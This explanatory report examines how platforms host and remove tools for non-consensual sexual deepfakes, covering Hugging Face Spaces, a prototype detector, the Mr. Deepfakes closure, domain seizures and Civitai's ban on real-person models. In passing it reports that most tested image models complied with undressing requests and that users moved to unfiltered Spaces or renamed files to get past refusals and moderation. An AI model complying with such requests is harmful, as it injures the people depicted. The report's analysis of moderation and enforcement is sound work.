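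Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not market their Spaces for sexual content. The share is probably higher on Spaces that openly offer to undress people, but it could be lower on other general editors, especially established ones with regular users. People whose requests Gemini has refused have more reason to try an unknown Space than people who only want to remove a background, which a mainstream service will do. The experiment still shows that an ordinary-looking editor on Hugging Face can attract hundreds of abusive requests within days, so a developer who publishes one without a filter can reasonably expect some visitors to misuse it.

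### Could Hugging Face filter its Spaces?

Hugging Face did not at first answer WIRED's questions about its moderation. It later responded, according to a Joint Economic Committee letter that was written two days after the article appeared and cites WIRED for the response. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

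That position has a reasonable basis, because no single filter could interpret every Space's inputs and outputs. A Space can run almost any code its owner writes. One may take a sentence and return a picture, while another may have sliders or buttons, or send the work to another company's computers.

Bouchaud, however, told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter what went into and came out of a system. On 5 August 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin announced that AI Forensics had built a prototype to test whether a Space could generate NCII. Bouchaud and Faddoul describe how it works:

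- It submits a picture of a person to an image-editing Space.
- Face-comparison software measures whether the person in the result still looks like the person in the original.
- Other software checks the result for nudity or sexual content.
- The system flags the Space if the result is sexual and the face still matches.

The face comparison is necessary because a sexual image of an invented person is not NCII, and Hugging Face does not prohibit all adult content. The prototype used existing, freely available software and found several Spaces that could undress people in images. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces at the time ran on Gradio, a common framework for building demos. Gradio normally provides a standard way for other programs to send requests, so an automated tester does not need to be adapted to each Space by hand.

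The prototype can miss some kinds of abuse. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and a strict setting will let some altered faces through. A nudity detector may miss degrading images of clothed women, which some visitors to the experimental Spaces had requested. The system also can't catch a tool that generates images of a celebrity from a typed name, because there is no original photograph to compare. Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding celebrity recognition, but consider this a small gap because 96% of the NCII requests they received concerned people who were not public figures.

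The paper does not report error rates or the number of Spaces tested, so it is hard to know how well the prototype would work at a larger scale. A face match also can't establish consent, because the software would give the same result if someone made a nude image of themselves.

Both sides can be right because they are discussing different measures. Hugging Face rejected filtering every request across the platform. The prototype occasionally tests a Space and doesn't examine what its users submit. The prototype shows that Hugging Face could look for dangerous Spaces automatically, but not that the company could scan all traffic on the site.

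Hugging Face could also require a standard output filter on image-editing Spaces that use Gradio and test the rest individually, which would go further than occasional testing without filtering everything. An owner might pass a test and then remove the filter, so the company would have to repeat the tests at unpredictable times and whenever the code changed. People could still download the model and run it at home, but most visitors use a Space to avoid that work.

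Filters would also block fewer legitimate uses than removals. Seven of the nine leading models complied with the request to undress someone, so deleting every Space that could do so might remove most of the site's popular image editors. An output filter would leave their ordinary functions available. It would sometimes block a medical picture or a consensual nude, but that seems a minor drawback for a free public demo, particularly if users with a lawful need can still run the model themselves.

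### What happens when someone reports a model

Journalists have tested Hugging Face's enforcement by sending it links. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported on dozens of models made to generate sexual images of female celebrities, including one meant to produce a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Many had explicit filenames, so finding them did not require the harder checks described above. A few accounts appeared to have uploaded much of the material.

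Transformer found that thousands of likeness models were still on the site a week after 404 Media had reported on them. Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said the team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report any they knew of. Tousignant did not answer further questions about whether the company searched for such models itself.

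After Transformer sent the links, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left others up, including a video model that referred to the actress's appearance in a film from when she was 15. The company had not banned the prolific uploaders, and Transformer quickly found more of their models. Closing those accounts would have been more efficient than waiting for a report on each file.

Kamachee and colleagues write that some models remained on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite multiple requests to remove them. Transformer's article supports a weaker claim. The model of the teenage-looking actress had been online for almost five months when the article appeared, but that period began with the upload, not a complaint. The case shows that Hugging Face failed to find an openly sexual model on its own, but not how long the company takes to act on a report.

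Transformer covered the subject again in June 2026. WIRED says it found more than a dozen tools on Hugging Face that people could use to make sexual deepfakes of prominent politicians. A month later, WIRED found pages promoting nudify services. Bouchaud and Semenzin found others that compared undressing services by price and how well they preserved a person's face. Some of the promotional pages disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, but it is unclear whether that was why.

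Those pages were ordinary text that a moderator could have found with a search and understood without running a model, so they don't show that Hugging Face's main difficulty is technical. The uneven removals of uncensored language models in October 2026, which Stokel-Walker described, also involved descriptions that anyone could read. General image editors are a much harder problem because they give no sign of a harmful purpose, but the company has also left up material that openly advertised one.

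These investigations can't show how often Hugging Face enforces its rules successfully. Journalists and researchers looked for models that were still online, so they would not have seen any that the company had already removed. It may delete many harmful models without publicity. To calculate a success rate, an outsider would need to know how many reports the company receives, how quickly it responds and how many harmful models it finds on its own.

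### After the audit

Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, asked for some of those numbers in her letter to Clément Delangue on 30 July 2026. She asked how many Spaces Hugging Face had identified as capable of generating NCII and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. She also asked what review a Space went through before the public could use it, and how someone could notify the company that a hosted tool had produced an intimate image of them.

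Hassan asked Hugging Face whether it had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs, and what exactly had prevented it. A precise answer would help separate what the company cannot do from what it has decided would cost too much or inconvenience developers. She set a deadline of 20 August, but it is not clear whether Hugging Face replied.

*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content.

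Hugging Face does not seem to have responded by rewriting its content policy. ConductAtlas captured the text on 22 August 2026 and had recorded no change by its last successful capture on 21 October. The policy is dated 10 April 2025 but contains the duty that eSafety announced seven months later, so the printed date may not reflect every revision. The policy already prohibits NCII, so Hugging Face could add filters or hire moderators to enforce it better without changing the wording.

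On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require developers to use Nvidia's hardware.

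Nvidia could easily afford the staff and computing power for much more testing, but its commercial incentives are mixed. According to Fortune (2026), some of its largest customers are designing their own chips, and Nvidia sees open-weight models as an important source of future revenue. It therefore has reason to make uploading and running models as easy as possible. It also has reason to avoid a scandal over sexual images of children, especially with 200,000 companies using the platform.

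Delangue wants Hugging Face to grow from 18 million users to 100 million within a few years. At that size, the company could not rely on journalists to send it links to harmful content, and even a small rate of misuse would affect many more people. Building safeguards into the standard tools for creating Spaces would also cost less than pursuing individual developers afterwards.

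## What happened when earlier deepfake sites and tools were taken down?

What remains after a takedown depends on whether it removed images, a forum or software. When an image site closes, visitors lose its library, but anyone who saved a picture still has it. When a forum closes, its members lose an audience and the people who answered their questions, but keep their skills and files. When a developer withdraws a program, everyone who has already downloaded it can still use and share it.

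### Reddit's ban in 2018

Ding and colleagues recount that in December 2017, Reddit users used a face-swap model to make dozens of fake nudes of female celebrities. They gathered in a forum called r/deepfakes, which gave the technique its name. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018.

Reddit's ban removed the forum where members met, but they could still run the software on their own computers. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that Mr. Deepfakes, a site devoted to sexual deepfakes, launched a week later. The timing suggests that the ban prompted the new site, but it doesn't show how many of the forum's members joined.

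Forums were more important then than they would be now, because beginners struggled with the early programs and needed someone to ask. Ding and colleagues note that DeepFaceLab, a widely used open-source face-swap program, had direct ties to Mr. Deepfakes. People who had learned the technique on Reddit could therefore find software and advice on the new site, although casual Reddit users were presumably less likely to come across it.

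### DeepNude and GitHub

DeepNude, the undressing program from 2019, was much easier to use. Its developer withdrew it that June, within days of the first press coverage. Official sales and updates ended, but copies and rebuilt versions soon circulated, including on GitHub, which removed several in July.

The DeepNude name also outlasted the program. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online harms, found that searches for DeepNude still led people to similar tools and that advertisers reused the names of defunct apps. A banned product's reputation can therefore bring customers even to successors that share none of its code.

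GitHub's response to DeepNude covered only copies of that program. General face-swap code, which has lawful uses in film and satire, stayed on the site. In 2023 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, put GitHub on its annual "Dirty Dozen" list, partly for hosting the software behind sexual deepfakes. GitHub adopted its present rule against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) projects the following year. The campaign may have had some influence, but GitHub was also responding to wider concern about synthetic media.

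The rule is much less effective against code that its author presents as a general image tool, and anyone with a copy of a deleted project can upload it again with a new name and a bland description. In the summer of 2026, 4chan users who discussed AI image generation still often linked to GitHub, though many of those links may have led to ordinary software.

### Mr. Deepfakes

For seven years, Mr. Deepfakes hosted deepfake porn videos, let users commission new ones and taught people how to make them. At one point researchers counted about 43,000 videos on the site, with more than 1.5 billion views. Traffic reportedly peaked at 13 million visitors a month (Turner, *Notorious Deepfake Porn Site Mr. Deepfakes Shuts Down for Good*). Most videos showed celebrities, but NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) mentions several cases of people who were not public figures.

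Far fewer people made the material than watched it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro take their figures for the site from Han and colleagues, who counted 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts. In the forums, members discussed how to make deepfakes and requested new ones. If the site closed, millions of viewers would therefore lose a free and familiar library, while contributors would mostly lose an audience and some customers.

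Mr. Deepfakes shut down on 5 May 2025. In a notice on the site, its operators blamed the permanent loss of a "critical service provider" and of data, and warned that any site claiming to be a relaunch would be fake. 404 Media confirmed in *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* that the videos and forums were gone, but could not establish which provider had left or why.

The site closed a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images, and just after journalists contacted a Canadian man about his part in running the site. Either event could have persuaded a provider to leave or the operators to stop, and the notice could still be true. Nobody can therefore confidently credit the closure to the law, the press or a company enforcing its terms.

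SWGfL, the charity that runs Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, welcomed the closure as a milestone but called it "only one small brick removed from a towering wall" in *Mr. Deepfake Is Down, But the Threat of Synthetic Sexual Media Remains*. The charity pointed out that most of the tools were openly available on reputable platforms.

### What followed the closure

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro provide the main measurement of what happened next, using posts they collected from three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. Site A is a large forum for sexual media with a section for fakes, Site B is an imageboard whose users tag their posts by category, and the third is 4chan's Adult Requests board. The researchers don't name the first two, to avoid sending them visitors.

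To estimate what would have happened without the bill and the closure, they used synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they built a weighted mix of other sexual sections on the same site, choosing weights that made the mix closely match the deepfake section's activity before 28 April 2025, when the House passed the bill. They treated the gap between the section and the mix after that date as the combined effect of the bill and the closure.

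They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it had been the one affected, and ranked all the sections by how sharply each departed from its own mix. A rank of 1 means the deepfake section departed most. The p-value is the deepfake section's rank divided by the number of sections. It is roughly the chance of ranking that high if nothing special had happened.

| Section and measure | Average weekly gap | Rank |
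|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests: posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| Site A, fakes: posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Site A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Site B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Site B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Site B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Site B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |

The closure did not cause a general decline on these sites. Five of the seven measures rose more than any comparison section did, and the other two did not change significantly. The 4chan result is statistically weaker than it looks because, with only ten sections, the lowest possible p-value is 0.1.

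It is much less certain that the extra activity came from people who had left Mr. Deepfakes. That site had 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week, and the increase on Site A alone was more than five times that. Posts on different sites are not directly comparable, and Mr. Deepfakes may have been busier towards the end, but its contributors would have had to post far more than before to account for the difference. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that each of the three sites had more activity in the period they studied than Mr. Deepfakes had in its whole life. They did not follow individual accounts between sites, so there is no direct count of people who moved.

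Better tools are a plausible alternative explanation. Alibaba's Wan video models spread during the same months and would have made deepfakes easier to produce, but not the other kinds of pornography in the comparison. The synthetic control can't separate that effect from the closure's. Civitai also banned models of real people that May, which may have sent some users elsewhere.

The timing also makes the law's effect harder to isolate. The gap in activity on Site A began to appear in mid-March, well before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or the sites may have been reacting to the UK's Online Safety Act, which required many of them to assess their risks from illegal content by 16 March. When the researchers moved the starting date back to that deadline, the average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April after an incident, and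 returned only three days before the vote.

Site B's "AI-generated" tag covers images made with AI whether or not they show a real person, so a rise in its use is poor evidence of a rise in NCII. As the law approached, the site's users may also have stopped using the "Celebrities" tag without posting any less.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 randomly chosen threads on the 4chan board and classed 86.1% as requests for AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Mr. Deepfakes had mainly hosted deepfakes of celebrities. Any of its users who moved to 4chan joined a community whose usual targets were probably less able to get help.

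We don't know how the audience changed, because the study counted posts and contributors, not views. People who only wanted to watch may have found the alternatives less convenient, so total viewing could have fallen even while posting rose.

### Where the teaching continued

The Mr. Deepfakes forum had also taught newcomers, and similar help was still available elsewhere after the site closed. On 9 June 2025, five weeks after the closure, Medeiros and colleagues began collecting comments from a long-running series of threads on 4chan's "random" board. They found 156 LoRA adapters, made to depict 141 female celebrities, and plenty of technical help. In six Reddit forums over the same period, they found links to 54 commercial nudify apps.

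4chan has no private messages, accounts are optional and threads soon disappear. Its users made up for this by keeping guides on a text-hosting site, putting adapters and training pictures on file-sharing services, and using Telegram and other messaging apps for private exchanges. They also posted links to web archives where others could recover removed files. Deleting a 4chan thread would not have removed anything stored on these other services. However, the people in the threads may already have been on 4chan before the closure, so their activity shows that teaching continued but not that the closure moved it there.

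The arrangement also makes measurement harder. Medeiros and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2025, when the community moved to a different 4chan board whose archive was much harder to copy. A researcher who saw only the original board would have recorded a sudden collapse in activity.

4chan's Adult Requests board closed in May 2026. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), a study of deepfakes of European politicians, reports that Open Measures had found daily activity on the board nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026. Technical discussion continued elsewhere on the site, but people who wanted someone else to make an image lost the busiest known place to ask.

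### The 2026 seizures

In June 2026, US authorities seized two domains that had published sexual deepfakes of famous women, using a warrant based on the Take It Down Act. It was the first seizure of a domain under that law, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France. On 10 June, French police arrested a man in Nice and seized cryptocurrency.

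According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), French investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos depicting 14,000 people on a site with 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month. The article adds that a 47-year-old man was accused of being an administrator of the site.

Seizing a domain redirects a web address but leaves the files on the server, and an operator who still has them can buy another address the same day. The arrest made this harder because the person arrested allegedly had the files and the passwords. Neither the seizure nor the arrest affects the copies that 200,000 account holders may have saved.

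Search engines can also keep listing pages that no longer open. In July 2026, Shultz searched 160 domains linked to deepfakes and similar material for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union. Google still returned 47 records from one domain more than a month after it was seized. A follow-up study, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), covered the 720 members of the European Parliament and found such leftover records for 26 of them. Only eight had manipulated images of themselves live on the sites searched.

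These leftover search results do less harm than an image, since anyone who clicks on one reaches a police notice. But they can still connect a politician's name with pornography, and a determined searcher can learn from them what once existed. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a domain automatically once authorities seize it. That seems easy to do, because the authorities already know the exact address and nobody has to judge the images one by one.

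Their audit also found that, for 22 members of the European Parliament, "gateway" sites placed a link to a nudify app beside the politician's biography, social media accounts or official portrait. Removing sexual images can't address these pages because they don't need to contain any. Visitors make the images themselves after following the link.

A larger round of seizures followed in New York, where the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced on 14 September that it had taken 12 domains selling sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The office promised to watch for the same sites reappearing under new names. Lane (2026), in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, reports that the case began with one woman's complaint. Nobody had been charged, and the district attorney, Alvin Bragg, acknowledged that many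 more such sites were operating.

Shultz credits the office's seizure of eight domains with ending the exposure of 19 of the 147 members of parliament in the July audit. This benefits those 19 people, at least while the material stays offline. But the audits tracked names in search results rather than the sites' customers, so they can't show where the customers went.

### The companies that keep the sites running

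Bragg told reporters that he was interested in "the infrastructure of crime", starting with the companies that host the content. *The Backbone of Abuse*, published two weeks later in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, shows how few companies that might involve. Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale examined 400 web addresses that they had found through keyword searches and Google Alerts, and identified 88 sites hosting AI-generated NCII, 38 of them dedicated to it. They then used public tools to look up the companies behind each site (Cole, 2026, *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*).

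Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) gives the detailed counts for the dedicated sites. One site can use several providers for the same service, so some totals exceed 38.

| Service | Most common provider | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Cloudflare | 33 of 43 identifications |
| Content delivery | Cloudflare | 34 of 54 identifications |
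| Turning a web address into a location | Cloudflare | 34 of 39 identifications |
| Security certificates | Google | 31 of 38 sites |
| Advertising | Google | 20 of 40 identifications |
| Domain registration | Namecheap | 13 of 38 sites |
| Software for managing pages | WordPress | 24 of 27 identifications |
| Email | Proton Mail | 6 of 19 identifications |

The hosting figure may be misleading because Cloudflare often relays traffic between a site's visitors and the server that holds its files. A public lookup may therefore show Cloudflare when another company is the host. If Cloudflare withdrew, such a site would still exist, but it would lose Cloudflare's protection against attacks and its real host would be easier to identify.

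Losing some of the other services would harm a site more than losing others. A site can get a new security certificate for free, and nobody can take WordPress's open-source software away from someone who has installed it. WordPress made this point to Cole, though Farid replied that the related company WordPress.com does host sites. Losing advertising would cut an operator's income, while losing a domain would break every existing link and bookmark to the site. The study identifies the companies the sites used but doesn't show what would happen if those companies left. Mr. Deepfakes is the closest thing to a test, but its operators reported losing their data as well as a provider.

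The sites were also easy to find. Novaknown reports that 34 of the 38 appeared within the first two pages of Google's results, though some of the searches used a site's name or full address, so this does not show what a search for a victim's name would return. The finding still seems to conflict with Shultz's view that the people who produce deepfakes have moved out of public view since the big closures. Both may be right if makers have become more private while the sites that display their work remain public. The researchers searched in February and March 2026, before the year's seizures, so some of the 38 may since have gone.

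All these companies forbid illegal use of their services. Google told Cole that it could not investigate without the specific domains, and Cloudflare, Namecheap and Proton did not respond. Cloudflare's transparency report for the first half of 2025, which Novaknown cites, lists no voluntary domain terminations and, in a separate category, 1,475 terminations involving CSAM. Cloudflare can evidently cut off many sites when it considers the material serious enough.

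Nudify apps have a similar weakness. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that their websites depended on highly concentrated infrastructure and that a fairly small number of connected operators often ran them. Cutting off one of these sites, like closing a Space, stops its customers from making new images until they find another service. But many operators route payments through cryptocurrency intermediaries, and most of the Telegram bots that ISD examined accept Telegram's own currency, which users can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. An operator who loses a website may therefore still be able to reach customers and collect their money.

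## What happened when Civitai banned models of real people?

In May 2025, Civitai deleted its models and images of real people after months of pressure from payment companies. This is the best-documented case of a large host banning such models, largely because Civitai explained its decisions in public posts. Those posts give only Civitai's side of the dispute and don't name the companies that made the demands.

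### The rule before the ban

Civitai had always prohibited sexual images of real people but allowed the models needed to make them, so someone could download a likeness model and a sexual adapter and combine them off the site. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Maiberg (2025) reports that he repeatedly saw members of groups devoted to non-consensual images explain how to make pornography of YouTubers, Twitch streamers and barely known Instagram users, with links to the models on Civitai. They generated the images on their own machines or rented ones, then posted them on porn sites, Telegram and social media, where Civitai's rule did not apply.

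Enforcement seems to have been uneven even on Civitai's own pages. In *Facial Recognition*, a post on the company's feedback board, a user complained that people frequently uploaded sexual images made with likeness models. The user thought moderators would quickly catch images of very famous people but might dismiss a report about someone they didn't recognise, such as a less famous person from outside the English-speaking world. A single complaint doesn't show how common the problem was, but any system that relies on recognising faces would have this weakness.

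Civitai also tried filtering prompts. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that on the day 404 Media published an investigation of the site, the company began blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. The filter covered only Civitai's own image generator, so it did not affect anyone who had downloaded the models.

Around the same time, another new filter stopped the generator from making any sexual images, and users complained. A notice on the site then announced "a new potential inference partner", another company that could run the models, and said sexual images might return the next day. Civitai could apparently get around one supplier's restrictions by finding another.

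In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for models of real people. The ban covered only paid public requests, so anyone could still train a likeness model and publish it for free. Old requests also stayed on the site. Ghosh and colleagues collected the publicly listed bounties apparently around the end of January 2025, about five months after the ban, and their data still included 323 requests for real people. Closed bounties no longer paid anyone, but their pages still showed the request and usually some example pictures.

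### How the payment companies applied pressure

To charge a bank card, a website needs a processor, a company that passes the payment through the banks and card networks. The processor can set conditions or end the contract, and a site that most processors consider risky has few alternatives. Civitai was especially exposed because image generation and training brought in about 95% of its revenue in 2024, and users paid for both with Buzz.

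In late August 2024, Civitai announced that it was moving to the payment provider Paddle, which let customers use PayPal and Alipay (*Paddle*, 2024). Civitai's later posts do not name the processor that cut it off, so it is unclear whether it was Paddle.

In January 2025, payment processors told Civitai to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments, the company explained nine months later (Civitai, 2025). They would not accept better moderation or a smaller amount of adult content instead. The demand covered sexual material in general, most of which showed invented people. Civitai could have complied and still kept thousands of likeness models whose example pictures showed people clothed.

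Civitai tried to compromise. In April 2025 it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, firearms pointed at people, fetishes involving bodily excretions, and "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis, according to 404 Media. The same update stopped users from earning money from real people's likenesses and made content depicting them harder to find.

Civitai lost its card processor despite the ban. On 20 May, it told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that they had three days left to buy Buzz or memberships by card. It blamed payment companies for treating AI platforms that allow adult content as high risk, even if the content is legal and moderated. The processor withdrew on 22 May, a day early and without warning.

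Some users asked why Civitai didn't restore the old rules, since the new ones had not kept card payments running. The company replied that payment processors specializing in riskier businesses would not begin talks unless the new rules stayed. To raise cash, it sold annual memberships and large packs of Buzz, and it prepared to accept cryptocurrency and American bank transfers. It expected to take cards again the following month, but card payments did not return until October, and then only for a version of the site without adult content.

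### The ban of May 2025

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the full ban on 22 May, the day card payments stopped. The ban applied to any model or image of a real person, famous or private, even if the content was harmless. It also covered fan art of film characters that looked like the actor, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Uploaders could still access their own files for a short time before Civitai deleted them.

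Civitai said specialist payment companies required the ban as a condition of further talks, and that it had to be complete that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed. Both laws may have influenced the decision, but the deadline came from the payment talks.

The new rule was much easier to apply than the old one because moderators only had to decide whether a model depicted a real person, not guess whether someone would use a clothed likeness for pornography. That is simple for a film star, but Maiberg pointed out that automated systems could not recognise models of lesser-known people, and it was unclear how Civitai meant to stop users uploading them.

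Civitai has since described its moderation as overlapping checks, including text scanning, image classification, detection of celebrities and other "persons of interest", and a game in which users help review content. Text scanning can catch a name, and face detection can catch a face already on file. Neither does much to protect a private person whose name is not in the listing, so she depends on somebody noticing the model and reporting it.

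Civitai quickly removed the models it already knew about. By 27 May, Telegram users were complaining that the likeness models were gone, and Maiberg's own searches confirmed it. For years, the site had flagged such models as depicting real people, so it probably already had a list of them.

404 Media later reported that Wagner and Cetinic had found at least 50,000 deleted likeness models. In January, they had counted 33,804 flagged adapters. At the pace of late 2024, users would have uploaded roughly another 10,000 by late May. The rest of the difference may come from faster uploading, models without a flag, or a different way of counting.

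The ban did not cover adapters for sexual acts and anatomy, so someone who already had a model of a real person's likeness could still download one of these adapters from Civitai and use the two together to make sexual deepfakes.

### What happened to the deleted models

Some users had started saving models before the full ban, when Civitai first warned that payment companies wanted changes. Their Discord server had over 100 members by 27 May and later grew to several hundred. Civitai made files inaccessible sooner than they expected, and one member estimated that there were "many thousands such models" they could not back up. On Telegram, a prolific maker of non-consensual images said they had been affected by the removals, while others urged people to download whatever was left.

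By July the archivists had put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. They shared a program, also hosted on Hugging Face, for copying files across in batches. Most of the models depicted female celebrities and lesser-known internet personalities, but two depicted Vladimir Putin and could have been used for satire.

The copies on Hugging Face had bland names such as "Test model", and a separate website matched each one to its old Civitai listing. Someone who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. This made the files less convenient for casual users, but it also hid them from moderators and from the people they depicted, who might search for their own names and wrongly conclude that no copy existed there.

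The 5,000 copies on Hugging Face amount to about a tenth of the 50,000 deleted models, but other copies presumably survived on people's own computers or on smaller hosts. The archivists may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case these copies would meet more than a tenth of the demand. On the other hand, a single model could have several copies on Hugging Face, so the 5,000 may cover less than a tenth of the deleted models.

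Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's repeated requests for comment. Transformer found thousands of the models still on the site a week after 404 Media's article. It is unclear when Hugging Face removed the rest, how many requests that took, or whether it ever removed them all. Later reports of models that named real people don't settle this, because a search for names would have missed any archived copy with a generic title.

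### Tensor.art and Stability AI

Tensor.art was an obvious alternative for people leaving Civitai, since it also had both a model library and an image generator. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025), Tensor.art announced on 11 July 2025 that it was "temporarily" restricting models, tools and posts connected with pornography or real celebrities, again because of payment processors. The restriction seems to have lasted, since Kamachee and colleagues found Tensor.art still moderating such material that December.

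The two hosts competed for the same users, and both were vulnerable because they depended on card processors. When Civitai's generator stopped making sexual images, the company could look for another computing provider. Finding another way to charge ordinary customers' cards was much harder, because many processors had similar objections to adult AI content.

Pressure from payment companies forced two specialised hosts to act within weeks, but it had far less influence on Hugging Face, where thousands of the models ended up. Hobbyists could upload the archived models there for free, and the company does not depend on selling them adult images.

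The model developer Stability AI added a further restriction when it changed its acceptable-use policy, effective 31 July 2025, to prohibit sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Stability AI's core models would no longer be available in the site's generator. The change gave Stability AI some influence over Civitai, which ran its models openly and wanted to stay within the rules, but had little effect on people who ran their own copies at home.

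### Civitai in late 2026

Civitai eventually got card payments back by moving them to a separate site without adult content. In August 2025 it launched Civitai Green, a view of the main site that filtered out adult content. In October it made Green a separate site that accepted cards through Stripe, a large payment company, while the main site kept its adult material and did not accept cards. Civitai's virtual currency, Buzz, now came in three colours.

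| Currency | How users got it in October 2025 | What it could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Free, as a reward for activity | Non-adult images on both sites, and adapter training |
| Green | By card on Civitai Green | Images on Civitai Green |
| Yellow | Bought without a card on the main site, or earned there from other users | Images on the main site, including adult ones |

Civitai split into two sites in April 2026, when civitai.com dropped adult content and civitai.red took over the full catalogue. Sogni, a competitor, says civitai.red accepts only cryptocurrency.

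Civitai's changelogs, collected by Releasebot, broadly fit that description. They mention a screen for cryptocurrency deposits and members who pay by card. They show that civitai.com pays contest prizes in green Buzz, while winners on civitai.red can choose yellow Buzz. But they don't establish that cryptocurrency is the only way to pay on civitai.red.

Software checks the text of a civitai.com listing for mature content as the creator types. But the model files are the same on both sites, so the split has much less effect on what a downloaded model can do than on what visitors see and how they pay.

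In September 2026 Civitai's adult site, civitai.red, removed its April 2025 rule against sexual content involving mind-altered states, though it still prohibits non-consent and the use of drugs in sexual content. The changes to the terms that Civitai announced that September and October did not lift the ban on real people or introduce the consent checks that the company had suggested in May 2025 as a possible way to bring back some likeness models.

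Civitai was willing to reverse a rule it had adopted to satisfy payment companies once its adult site could operate without card payments. But it has apparently kept its ban on models of real people, which suggests it now has other reasons for the ban, such as new laws or a wish to avoid more bad publicity.

How well Civitai enforces the ban is harder to judge. In October 2026 it began refusing uploads of files already live under another creator's name, mainly to stop people taking credit for others' work. Civitai used hashes to identify the files it hosted, so the same technique could block exact copies of the 50,000 deleted likeness models, but the company's announcement does not mention this use. The same week, Civitai stopped checking the captions people write for their training pictures. It now checks only the word that will activate the finished adapter, so it checks less of the text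 that might reveal a real person's name.

In November 2026 Civitai also opened a service that lets users hire creators to make things such as LoRA adapters. The company holds the customer's Buzz until the customer accepts the work, and the creator receives it 48 hours later. This gives custom models another paid market alongside bounties. If customers can make their requests privately, outsiders will find it harder to check for ones involving real people than they did with public bounties.

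There is no good recent count of likeness models on Civitai. Wang and colleagues found 935 in 2026, but these were spread over eight hosts, and their search probably missed many others.

Civitai's recent traffic is also uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues put the audience at 12 to 13 million unique visitors a month in November 2024, but this figure, like their count of registered users, may be out of date. The site still attracts newcomers. In late August and early September 2026, a fault blocked email sign-in for people who had typed a capital letter before the @ in their address. It affected 898 addresses, most from people trying to join. Most people type their address in lower case, so the total number of new sign-ups was probably many times higher.

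### What lawful users lost

These changes also hurt people who had nothing to do with deepfakes. The number of users buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. Civitai paid creators from a pool that depended on the previous month's revenue, and it warned in May that both the pool and creators' other earnings would probably shrink. It did not publish the size of the loss, which can't be inferred from the drop in buyers because those who remained may have spent more or less than the average customer did before.

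Activity on the site seems to have fallen by less. In *Beyond the Peak* (2025), a Civitai user compared the number of images published in the first four days of July with the same days in the previous four months, and found a drop of 12%. Four days at the start of summer are too few to establish a trend. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the ban from the effects of the other new rules and the loss of card payments, which all came within about a month.

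From October 2025, free users who made adult images could no longer generate them with the Buzz (site credit) they earned through activity, even if the people in the images were entirely fictional. Civitai admitted that the change would hit this group hardest. It said card companies required it, but also argued that abusers had been using free credit to test the site's filters.

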